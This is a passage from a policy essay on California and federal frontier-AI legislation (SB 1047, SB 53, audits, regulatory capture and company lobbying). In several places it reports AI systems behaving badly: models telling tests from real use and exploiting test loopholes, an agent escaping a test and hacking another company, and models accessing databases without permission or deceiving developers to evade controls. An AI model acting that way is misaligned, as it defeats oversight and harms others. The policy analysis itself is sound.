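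Elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic wrote that it had applied the policy to two major launches and found it an effective way to manage risk and a reasonable burden. Although the launches could show that the burden was reasonable, they could hardly show that the policy was effective against catastrophe, because Anthropic also believed that most models of the time could not cause one.

Anthropic proposed a different law, under which any company that trained a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act if a company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, if it lied about the plan, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, a company would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way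 that contributed to the catastrophe.

Anthropic said that best practice did not yet exist, so its proposal leaves a court to decide what it should have been. The court would at least know what had gone wrong and what other developers had been doing, but it would act too late for the victims. Liability also deters least where the damage would be greatest, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

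Wiener amended the bill on 15 August partly in response to this letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Six days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic, 2024).

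Amodei listed three main benefits of the bill, and the third was that it would advance the science of AI safety. He had given the newness of that science as a reason not to prescribe rules too early, but he wrote that it was also a reason to push companies to invest in safety science instead of only in more powerful models. The bill would push them by making the quality of their safety plans count when courts decided liability, so a company that had never studied how people might misuse its model would be in a worse position than one that had.

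Lofgren and Amodei described the science in nearly the same way, but Lofgren concluded that California should put the bill aside, while Amodei thought the state should probably have a flexible version of it. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill has the same date as Amodei's letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety frameworks and would both have had to comply, so a developer's general interest in light rules cannot explain why they disagreed.

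Amodei's timetable shows the difficulty with waiting. He thought serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three, so the danger could easily arrive before the rules. That is presumably why he wanted some law in the meantime and doubted that Congress would act soon enough. He also saw that publishing plans would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak one and face only public disapproval.

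### Reliable enough for a company, too weak for a court

Yew and Judge describe a loop in the political use of this argument. Companies present the field of evaluations as rigorous when they defend voluntary frameworks and as nascent when they discuss binding law. Immaturity justifies more research, which then makes the evaluations look rigorous enough for voluntary frameworks to suffice.

Their examples are suggestive. In 2023 OpenAI told a government consultation that the science of risk evaluation was nascent. In 2025 it said it was investing in "science-backed" evaluations that would give indications with high precision (the share of flagged models that are really dangerous) and high recall (the share of dangerous models that the test flags). OpenAI could say that the field had improved in the two years between those statements. Anthropic's letter of July 2024 fits the charge better,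 because the company called its policy effective and the field nascent on consecutive pages.

Yew and Judge are less fair to Amodei's August letter. They quote both of his conclusions about the immaturity of the science as part of the case against binding regulation. But he narrowly favored a binding bill in that letter, and he gave the second conclusion as a reason to like the bill.

A company can consistently hold both positions. In the 20-model example, the test has a precision of one third and a recall of one half. Suppose that each dangerous model would do harm worth 100, and that safeguards costing 25 per model would prevent it. Adding safeguards to the six flagged models would cost 150 and prevent 200 in harm, while adding them to all 20 would cost 500 and prevent 400. So even this poor test is worth using. But a flag alone would not meet the usual standard in an American civil case,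 where the accuser must show that a claim is more likely true than false, because two out of three flagged models are harmless.

The difference justifies less than companies sometimes want it to. It is a good reason not to fine a developer merely because a test flagged its model, but it is no reason to reject a duty to run the test and add safeguards after a flag. The test is good enough for deciding whether to add safeguards, and a court can easily find out whether the company added them. If OpenAI's evaluations do achieve high precision and recall, even the objection to using their results in court mostly disappears.

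A company can still replace a bad test much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a law could require each company to follow whatever plan it has currently published, an approach Anthropic itself accepted in July 2024. The harder problem is that most of the harm from the two dangerous models the test misses would fall on the public, so a company may be content with a test that the public would consider far too weak.

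### The tobacco comparison

In their critique of evidence-based AI policy, Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more proof with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which promoted doubtful research and insisted that the evidence was too thin to justify action. Casper and his co-authors print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the letter that Lofgren and other House members sent to Newsom.

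The resemblance to the tobacco industry's argument doesn't show whether the speaker is right, because people will say the evidence is thin both when it is and when they want to hide strong evidence. The comparison would be more damaging if AI companies had been found publicly denying a danger that their own studies had confirmed. In the case of SB 1047, Anthropic told legislators that catastrophic misuse was probably coming. The comparison fits people who say the risk is unproven better than people who say the remedy is undeveloped, since tobacco companies spent decades disputing that cigarettes killed people.

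Casper and colleagues make the stronger argument that the available evidence depends on which harms are easy to measure and what companies choose to disclose. A system may also work well until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. A legislator who required a record of harm before acting would have found none after the ninth flight.

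*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. It appeared on 24 September, five days before the veto. Casper and colleagues also accuse five of its seventeen authors of hiding ties to companies that regulation might affect: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. Their roles included vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founder of firms such as World Labs, Databricks and Together AI.

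The article lists only universities and research institutes beside the authors' names. In October 2024 they added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but the note did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues are right that readers of a political article should have had that information. The omission does not refute the article, and its recommendations were not especially convenient for AI companies.

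Bommasani and colleagues set the high standard only for policies that commit a government heavily, reasoning that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good. They also wrote that transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse risks, suggested a registry of capable models, and called for systems to detect dangers before and after release. They proposed a blueprint matching possible events, such as a model gaining a certain ability, to policy responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about whether an event will happen could still agree on what to do if it does.

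Casper and colleagues reply that the article's milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them. One milestone, for example, is a taxonomy of AI risks, although researchers had already published one. Casper and colleagues worry that governments could pursue such goals for years without passing any rules. The article does allow for this kind of delay, because it lists the question of who should get which information as a subject for further study.

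In July 2025 all seventeen authors, with three new co-authors, wrote about the subject again and moved closer to their critics' position. They acknowledged that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and gave tobacco as an example. They now recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public, and that the law protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. This time they listed their outside roles, including Li's at World Labs and Stoica's at Databricks.

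### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor science can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules supply the missing information.

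They list 15 such measures, including a register of frontier models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute. California has since passed SB 53.

Companies may not produce this evidence on their own. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email can end up in front of a jury. A company that looks hard for problems may therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked. Requiring every developer to document risks would remove the advantage of not looking. It would also let courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that a cursory report could count against it.

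They consider the objection that process rules would lead to heavier ones, and reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, as evidence is supposed to do. That is a good answer to a company that fears what disclosure will reveal, but a weaker one to someone who fears that disclosure will mislead. An outside assessor who uses a poor test produces a poor report, and legislators may take it to mean that a model is safe. Newsom objected that SB 1047 could create a "false sense of security", though he was thinking of the models that the bill left out.

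The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the choice between acting and waiting as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both belonged to the group that wrote the report.

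Waiting helps only if the science improves, and in one important respect it has gotten worse. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A legislature that decided in 2024 to wait for dependable tests would now be further from having them in this respect, while models have become more capable.

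Process rules ease the dilemma because a government can start collecting information before deciding how dangerous the models are. Somebody must still decide when that information justifies stopping a release. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed would settle this in advance, but it could have the same problem as Anthropic's capability thresholds. A government that adopted such a blueprint would also have to decide what a company must do when a test result is ambiguous.

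## Legislators turn voluntary commitments into enforceable duties

A legislator who wants to regulate frontier AI has to name an act that companies must perform, persuade colleagues that companies can perform it, and give the attorney general a way to prove that a company didn't. An order to make models safe does none of these things. A company's promise to test whether each new model could help someone build biological weapons is a much better basis for a law, because the company has already described the act, presumably thought it could afford the testing when it made the promise, and should have records showing whether it ran the test.

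The adoption-gap claim therefore suits legislators. It lets them write a law without first settling what would make AI safe, and it makes the law awkward for companies to oppose, because they have to explain why they object to doing what they promised. But a promise is imperfect evidence that a measure can be enforced. A law that copied Anthropic's vague capability thresholds would have created a duty whose breach was very hard to prove.

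### Wiener takes the companies at their word

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, made this argument twice in August 2024. On 11 August he replied to Zoe Lofgren, who thought the science was too undeveloped for his bill. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the heart of the bill was to make the largest laboratories perform safety evaluations "that they have repeatedly committed to perform". The companies had made those commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He also pointed out that the bill was milder than licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023. Wiener gave much the same answer about the companies' commitments when OpenAI came out against the bill later that month.

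Lofgren had complained that the necessary standards did not exist. Wiener answered that NIST had just published a detailed draft on dangerous uses of AI models, and that the Seoul commitments were themselves a kind of standard. He added that legislators who wait for standards to become "completely clear" will never legislate. That was a little unfair to Lofgren, who had called the standards significantly underdeveloped but had not asked for complete clarity. However, she had not said how much clarity would be enough, and without a threshold, a legislature can keep waiting no matter what researchers achieve. Wiener's bill referred to NIST's standards and industry best practice so that the duties could change as the field did.

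Wiener's bill went further than he suggested. The duty to test came from the companies' promises, but the bill also required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it forbade the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train such models. A company could stand by its promise to test and still object to those provisions. Wiener's reply also did not address OpenAI's main objection, that the federal government should handle the matter instead of California. A company could agree with that and still want to keep its promise.

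### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and outsiders check what they say. Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 on that advice. A July draft of the bill included a formal finding that AI developers had "already voluntarily committed" to writing safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. After the legislature passed the bill in September 2025, Wiener's office announced in *What They Are Saying* that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments", and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made them.

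The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill on 16 July, when its author agreed to strengthen it, and again on 11 September, after he had agreed to weaken it. The two analyses, together with the committee's description of SB 1047, allow a duty-by-duty comparison.

| Duty | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 in its final form |
|---|---|---|---|
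| Safety plan | Adopt one before training, with cybersecurity and reasonable measures against critical harm | Publish one in "specific detail", including what the company will do at each danger threshold | Publish a framework that describes the company's approach to ten topics |
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm | Publish the results of the assessments in the plan, and the reasoning behind them | Publish summaries of the assessments and results |
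| Dangerous models | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Explain the decision to release | No ban, and no duty to explain the decision |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | Disclose whether the company can do so | Not among the ten topics |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor | Hire an auditor every year from 2030 | None, but describe any use of outside assessors |
| Models in internal use | Do not use a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish risk assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
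| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million for the worst first offence, $10 million for later ones | $1 million per violation |

The full set of duties in SB 53 applies only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with computing power above a very high threshold. Each of these companies must write a safety framework covering ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security for model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its own framework.

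SB 53 only loosely codifies the companies' commitments. The companies had promised to test their models, but the bill does not require any particular test. In the committee's description, it requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It therefore binds a company only to its current description of its own practice. This is a much smaller demand than SB 1047 made, and it largely avoids the objection that legislators don't know which tests to prescribe.

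### What the bill lost in two months

The July draft strengthened the "verify" half of "trust but verify." The committee compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam, and the author agreed to add yearly audits by independent firms. Commenters on the experts' report had warned that there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them. The committee therefore delayed the duty until 2030 to give the auditing market time to grow. It argued that government should encourage markets that serve the public when private demand is too weak.

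By early September the audit requirement had been removed, one of thirteen changes that the committee said were made to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reported that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The shortage of auditors is a poor reason for removing the requirement, because the four-year delay had already dealt with much of that problem. If legislators worried that there might still be too few auditors in 2030, they could have postponed the date again.

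The final version cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for minor mistakes a hundredfold. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. The maximum was $1 million for the first such offence and $10,000 for an innocent mistake that endangered nobody, which the company had 30 days to correct. The final version has a single maximum of $1 million, and the amount of the fine depends on severity. CalChamber and two other trade associations promptly complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

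SB 1047's penalties were far larger than SB 53's and could have reached $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat if a model cost $1 billion in computing power to train. But the state could have sought them only after a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, whereas under SB 53 it can fine a company for failing to file a report.

The changes to internal use matter because a company may run its most capable model for months before releasing it, and in that time thieves could steal the model or it could evade its developer's oversight. The July version would have required developers to publish their assessments of these risks. Now they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the public cannot see them. The trade associations objected even to these confidential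 summaries, because criminals or foreign spies might break into the state's files. That is a fair reason to keep the details of a weakness secret, but it hardly justifies hiding from voters whether a company found one.

The legislature also narrowed the incidents that companies must report, so reports may come too late to serve as warnings. In the July version, the theft of a model's weights counted whether or not anybody was hurt. In the final version, theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and hacks another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but injures nobody, the developer must report it only if it caused catastrophic harm or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

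Finally, contractors lost whistleblower protection, as did employees whose jobs don't involve the risk of critical incidents. Winshell called the remaining protection an illusion in the headline of a later article. That overstates the point, since the staff who assess these risks are still protected when they report them. But companies often hire outsiders to attack a model and look for dangers, and the law no longer protects them if they report what they find to the attorney general.

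### The incentive to promise less

A law that enforces promises makes them riskier to make. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run ten tests on every new model but runs eight, while another promises five and runs five. Only the first has broken the law, although it tested its model more thoroughly.

The fines alone give a company only a small reason to behave like the second developer. If each skipped test counts as a separate violation, and a company has a one-in-ten chance of skipping any promised test and paying the full $1 million, each promise costs it $100,000 in expected fines. Promising five tests instead of ten would save it $500,000, which is at most a thousandth of annual revenue for a company large enough for the law to cover. With a $10 million fine, it would save $5 million. The low penalty therefore does little to discourage companies from making promises or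 to make them keep the ones they make. A lawsuit from the state would probably worry a company more than the fine.

A third developer might promise five tests and run ten. Its model is as safe as if the developer had promised all ten, but the developer can later drop the extra five without breaking the law. It also doesn't have to mention the extra tests when it releases a model, because the required summaries cover only assessments made under its framework. A developer could commit to even less by promising "appropriate" testing, which it could claim to have done whether it ran two tests or twenty.

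Several parts of SB 53 limit these tactics:

- A company must address all ten topics, so it cannot leave out cybersecurity or internal use altogether.
- If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that cuts ten tests to five has to do so in public, although one that started with five has nothing to explain.
- It must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the best practices on which the industry agrees. If most of its rivals run ten tests, a company with five will find that paragraph embarrassing to write.
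- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance, so it cannot promise five tests in its framework and boast of ten that it never ran. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Each of these relies on somebody reading the frameworks and objecting. The July draft gave that job to the auditor, who would have reported broken promises and any passage too unclear to tell whether the company had complied. Without the auditor, vague language is safer for the company.

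Codification does not always prevent companies from withdrawing their safety commitments. In an early case, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, about five months after SB 53 became law. The law did not block the withdrawal because the state enforces only Anthropic's separate compliance document.

### Other states copy the model, and Illinois adds an audit

Legislators have found the approach easy to copy. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California finished with SB 53. That version also required a published safety plan, but it gave companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, nevertheless counts New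 York's framework, along with one in Illinois, among those that SB 53 inspired. California must have influenced later revisions of New York's bill.

John Bailey compared the three states' laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and concluded that mandatory transparency was the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He also credited transparency requirements with holding developers to their safety commitments. The institute is a free-market think tank, so its approval is some evidence that the approach appeals beyond the usual supporters of regulation.

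Singer and colleagues think SB 53 was a critical first step but should not be the last. They want California to develop more outside evaluators, ensure the government learns of serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors. They note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be. That decision will largely determine whether a vague promise is enough. Some of them were judging their own design. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had co-led the group that proposed "trust but verify", and he has since joined Anthropic. The weaknesses they list therefore deserve more attention than their unsurprising praise for the basic idea.

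None of this shows that the laws have made AI safer. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, which is a fairer standard for judging it. A published framework lets outsiders see what a company says it will do. But Singer and colleagues report that in the law's first year models exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, and such incidents can fall outside the law's reporting duty.

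Illinois's law, SB 315, requires an outside audit, a duty that California dropped. This goes beyond what companies were doing in 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently. It adds less to what companies have promised since, because the six that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to an external auditor or evaluator. But nobody can enforce the accord, so a law still adds something to it.

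An audit also solves only part of the problem with promises. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework will catch a developer that promised ten tests and ran eight, but will approve one that promised five and ran all five. To judge whether five tests are enough, the auditor needs a standard set by someone other than the company.

### California proposes to write the standard itself

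On 18 November 2026, a panel of four experts proposed that California, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for every AI company. Newsom had ordered the recommendations after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

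Several of the proposals would restore provisions that the legislature removed from SB 53 or that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists protection for whistleblowing contractors, wider reporting of incidents within 48 hours, and a duty for companies to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Newsom has a political interest in this change of position because he is widely expected to run for president, and he contrasted his plan with President Trump's willingness to leave regulation to the companies. That interest does not make the plan worse, and Newsom had already accepted in his veto message that California might need to act alone.

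The proposals on auditors go further than anything companies do voluntarily. The state would license auditors, could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, and would consider assigning evaluations itself, whereas developers now pick their own evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. His testimony is more credible than a rival's would be because he was describing his own side of the business. California had already started to build this market with two laws signed shortly before. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

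The proposed power to limit recursive self-improvement is not based on any existing voluntary practice. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes it as a cap on the computing power that a company may devote to having AI systems do AI research. The panel also wants companies to disclose how much computing power they use for this. Legislators could define such a cap clearly, and inspectors could check for breaches using records of computer use. But no company has shown that it can operate under a cap, and no study cited in support of the plan identifies a safe level. The argument for imposing a duty is that the process should be slowed down because nobody knows how to keep it under control.

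Wiblin, who advocates the plan, stresses that none of it is law. The legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to follow through and has conceded that California's AI rules are not currently the strongest in the country.

### Too weak a standard, or too early a burden

Critics who want stricter rules say that codification locks in an inadequate standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is nearly right, because the law doesn't require a company to promise to reduce such a risk. But a company must describe how it applies safeguards and then follow that description, so it does have a duty to reduce the risk if it promised to in its own framework.

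SB 53 holds each company to its own framework, and the scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest how much more a law could demand. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored roughly three times as high as the typical one. A legislature could instead hold every company to the best that any of them has promised, still using the industry's own words to define the duty. There would be less evidence that this is feasible, however, since no company has yet kept all those promises together.

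Supporters can reply that the standard has not frozen. Little more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, his experts proposed replacing much of it, and Illinois had already required audits. SB 53 also orders California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and companies, though not its duties. The danger of freezing the standard is greater at the federal level, which was the concern of Americans for Responsible Innovation. If Congress adopted SB 53's terms and overrode state laws, Illinois could lose its audits and California could not add its own.

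Business groups make the opposite complaint, that the law burdens companies before anyone knows what good practice is. In a joint letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CalChamber and two allies objected that 15 days may be too short to establish the facts of an incident and that the law would expose trade secrets. The bill already addressed most of these objections by letting companies amend a report when they learn more, redact trade secrets and security details, and use the model documentation they already publish as their transparency report.

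The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, argued that the bill required little compared with what the largest companies already did. If that is true, it answers most of the complaint about cost, but it also means supporters can't claim that the law changes much for those companies today. The law is useful because it makes less careful companies publish something and makes any retreat from current practice visible.

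The trade associations had a better point about who escapes the full duties. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model, and the state's own experts had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from writing a framework, however dangerous their models are. That keeps costs down for start-ups, but it also leaves small companies that have made no voluntary commitments with the fewest legal duties.

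The complaint about acting too early is stronger against the November proposals. Under SB 53, a company that thinks a test is worthless can leave it out. If the state sets the baseline, officials must choose the tests, and they may choose badly or update them too slowly. They could reduce that risk by starting with tests that several developers already run and requiring every developer to publish the results, without setting a pass mark yet. The developer that promised five tests would then have to run the others too.

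## Company support for binding rules and the charge of regulatory capture

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, a year after lobbying against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face the month before, and the company may have learned from the incident or been trying to repair its reputation. Darren Kimura, whose company, AI Squared, sells AI control systems, suggested that the extra expense could also be a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors. His criticism is more credible because he would probably sell more under such rules. He added that the rules might be necessary anyway.

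### Why a company might want a law that binds it

The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) applies this theory to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few large companies, while its cost is spread so thinly over the public that hardly anyone organizes against it. Dickinson adds that agencies often lack technical expertise and turn to the industry for guidance. Unsolved problems make agencies more dependent on the industry, because the people who understand those problems best may work for the companies being regulated.

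A company can profit from a law that raises its own costs if the law hurts its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). For example, a large developer might make an annual profit of $200 million and a small rival $8 million. Suppose a law requires each to employ a monitoring team, which costs $10 million a year whatever the size of the company. The small rival would lose $2 million a year and close, and its customers would bring the large developer another $15 million in profit.

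| Who must employ the team | Does the large developer already have one? | Change in its costs | Profit from the rival's customers | Net change in its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | No | +$10 million | $15 million | +$5 million |
| Every developer | Yes | 0 | $15 million | +$15 million |
| Large developers only | No | +$10 million | 0 | −$10 million |
| Large developers only | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

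A large developer gains most from a law that requires something it already does. But an exemption for small companies removes the whole gain, because the developer's small rivals stay in business.

A company may also want a law because it fears a competitor of its own size. For example, two developers might each earn $200 million before paying for a $10 million safety programme. If one drops the programme, it releases models sooner and takes $30 million in profit from the other. The higher risk of an accident, however, costs each developer $10 million on average. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and the risk costs each $20 million.

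With both programmes in place, each developer makes $190 million. Either could make $220 million by dropping its programme alone, which would leave the other with $150 million. The other would then drop its programme too, and each would make $180 million. A law that makes both keep their programmes leaves each developer $10 million better off and the public safer.

These motives should lead companies to ask for different laws. A company that wants protection from competition needs the law to cover small competitors, while one that fears being undercut needs it to cover its closest rivals, with inspections strict enough to catch them cheating.

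Companies have other reasons to accept a law. A single federal statute can replace several state laws, some of them stricter. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) gives trust as another reason, arguing that technical leadership will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to use it. A law can also limit a company's liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes giving developers protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI in exchange for submitting to private certification.

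Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is the best-known account of how such interests combine with moral arguments. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on religious grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed, and the two groups did not need to cooperate. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups, applied the story to AI. He compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and chief executives seeking protection from competition to the bootleggers.

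Anthropic fits the roles of both Baptist and bootlegger, because it warns about the danger and could also profit from the rules. But unlike the bootleggers, who never intended to obey the ban they benefited from, a developer that supports a safety law must comply with it or risk a penalty. The bootleggers' profits also weren't evidence that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have supported

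| Measure | Who is covered | What it would override | New duty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | No state or federal law | Follow its own framework or face a fine, and report serious incidents |
| OpenAI's call for a national law, September 2026 | A "handful" of well-resourced laboratories | Left open | Testing, outside assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports |
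| SB 813 and AB 1405, which both companies backed | Organizations that assess or audit AI | Nothing | None directly |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, reported in October 2026 | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | State and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Regular outside evaluation, reports to the Commerce Department, and possible court orders to halt a model |

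Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. This is an adoption-gap claim, and it makes Anthropic like the developer in the example that already has the team. But the law exempts small companies from its main duties, so Anthropic would gain nothing from the misfortune of the small companies in the example. Anthropic also argued that without a law, laboratories would be increasingly tempted to cut their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

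That fear was reasonable. Five months later Anthropic itself withdrew its pledge to pause, partly because its rivals had made no equivalent promise. Yet a company that worried about rivals cheating should also have wanted the yearly audit that legislators had just removed from SB 53. Anthropic suggested three improvements to the law, including more detail about tests and a way to update the rules, but it did not ask legislators to restore the audit. It called for mandatory outside evaluation later, in June 2026.

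On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for rules that went further than anything it had supported in 2025. Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that Congress should require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reports. Lehane also wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates human intent or established limits, and promptly warn any other organization whose systems a model had broken into.

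OpenAI had already introduced much of this monitoring, and it told California that the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has just taken on a large expense has a reason to want its competitors to bear it too. The law would still make everyone safer if the monitoring works, and OpenAI's competitors would have the same reason to support it once they had paid for their own monitoring.

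Lehane asked states to keep legislating until Congress acts and to converge on common safeguards, which Congress could then turn into a national law. He added that this should not freeze the requirements. But he did not say whether California could still set stricter requirements than the national law. If it could not, the national law might lower standards in the strictest states.

The two California bills are the least demanding of these measures. Governor Newsom signed both the day OpenAI announced its support, and Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* notes that Anthropic had endorsed them the month before. Under SB 813, a state agency will choose and regulate organizations that assess AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety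 Risks*. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling certain AI audits without registering with the state. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, so the companies' support is weak evidence that they are willing to accept binding rules.

SB 813 could have been much more valuable to developers. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early version, if an approved private body had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Ball, who proposed a similar exchange, was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill. Legislators dropped the presumption before Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, so it can't explain their support.

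The legislature also weakened AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a laboratory soon after the audit may not want to embarrass it, so the original rule would have helped protect against capture. The bill's history does not show who asked for the change.

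### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger.

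The government could also stop a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not use this power against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

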